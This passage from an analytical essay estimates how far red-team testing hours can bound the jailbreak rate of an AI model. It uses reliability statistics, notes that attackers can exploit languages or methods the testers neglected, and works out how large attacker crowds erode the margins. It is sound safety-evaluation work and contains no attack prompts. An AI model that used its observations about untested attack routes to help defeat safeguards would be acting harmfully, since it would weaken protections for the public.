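All these bounds apply to attackers who use the same kinds of attacks as the testers, in the same proportions. Suppose the testers spent 990 of the 1,000 hours on attacks in English and 10 on attacks in other languages, and that each group of attacks could reach ten of the 20 flaws. Applying N/(eT) to each group separately gives bounds of 0.0037 breaks per hour for English and 0.37 for the other languages. Attackers who divided their time equally between the two could then break the model about once every 5 hours instead of once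 every 136.

Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, works out the same effect for ordinary programs. In one example, 99% of the tests run one branch of a program and 1% run the other. If users run both branches equally often, the bound on the failure rate rises 17-fold.

Bishop also shows that testers can avoid this, at least in simple programs, by dividing their effort in proportion to the number of faults each part is likely to contain. In the language example, that means 500 hours for each group, and the bound is one break every 136 hours regardless of which languages attackers prefer. But the testers have to know what the groups are. A method that nobody tried has had zero hours of testing, so N/(eT) gives no limit for it. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, so its result sets no bound on them.

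Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas object to worst-case bounds partly because these bounds require a description of how people will use the software, which is notoriously hard to get. Attackers make the problem worse because they have a reason to try whatever the testers neglected.

### A thousand attackers

Even if the testers perfectly match the attackers, the developer still doesn't know how many attackers there will be. Suppose a developer has shown that a jailbreak takes at least 5,000 expert hours on average. By the rule of three, that requires 15,000 hours of testing without a jailbreak, or about seven and a half years of full-time work for one person. A lone expert working full time would then need at least two and a half years on average to jailbreak the model.

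A thousand such experts would use up the 5,000 hours in five hours. If their attempts are independent, the chance that none of them breaks the model in a 40-hour week is exp(−8), or about 0.03%.

To have a 90% chance of getting through that week without a break, the model would need an average time to a break of about 380,000 hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 1.1 million hours of testing without a break, or roughly 570 years of full-time work. Human testers can't do that much testing, even though one break per 380,000 hours would fall short of ultra-high reliability by aviation standards.

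Under the flat prior, if a model has gone T hours of testing without a jailbreak and attackers will spend E hours in total, the chance that none of them succeeds is T/(T + E). A 90% chance therefore requires T to be nine times E. In the public test of Constitutional Classifiers, the 339 people who passed at least one question spent an estimated 3,700 hours in a single week, so a 90% chance of withstanding that much effort would require about 33,000 hours of testing without a jailbreak. Many of the 3,700 hours may have repeated what others had already tried, so fewer hours of expert testing might be enough. But a large crowd is more likely to include someone who tries a method the testers never thought of.
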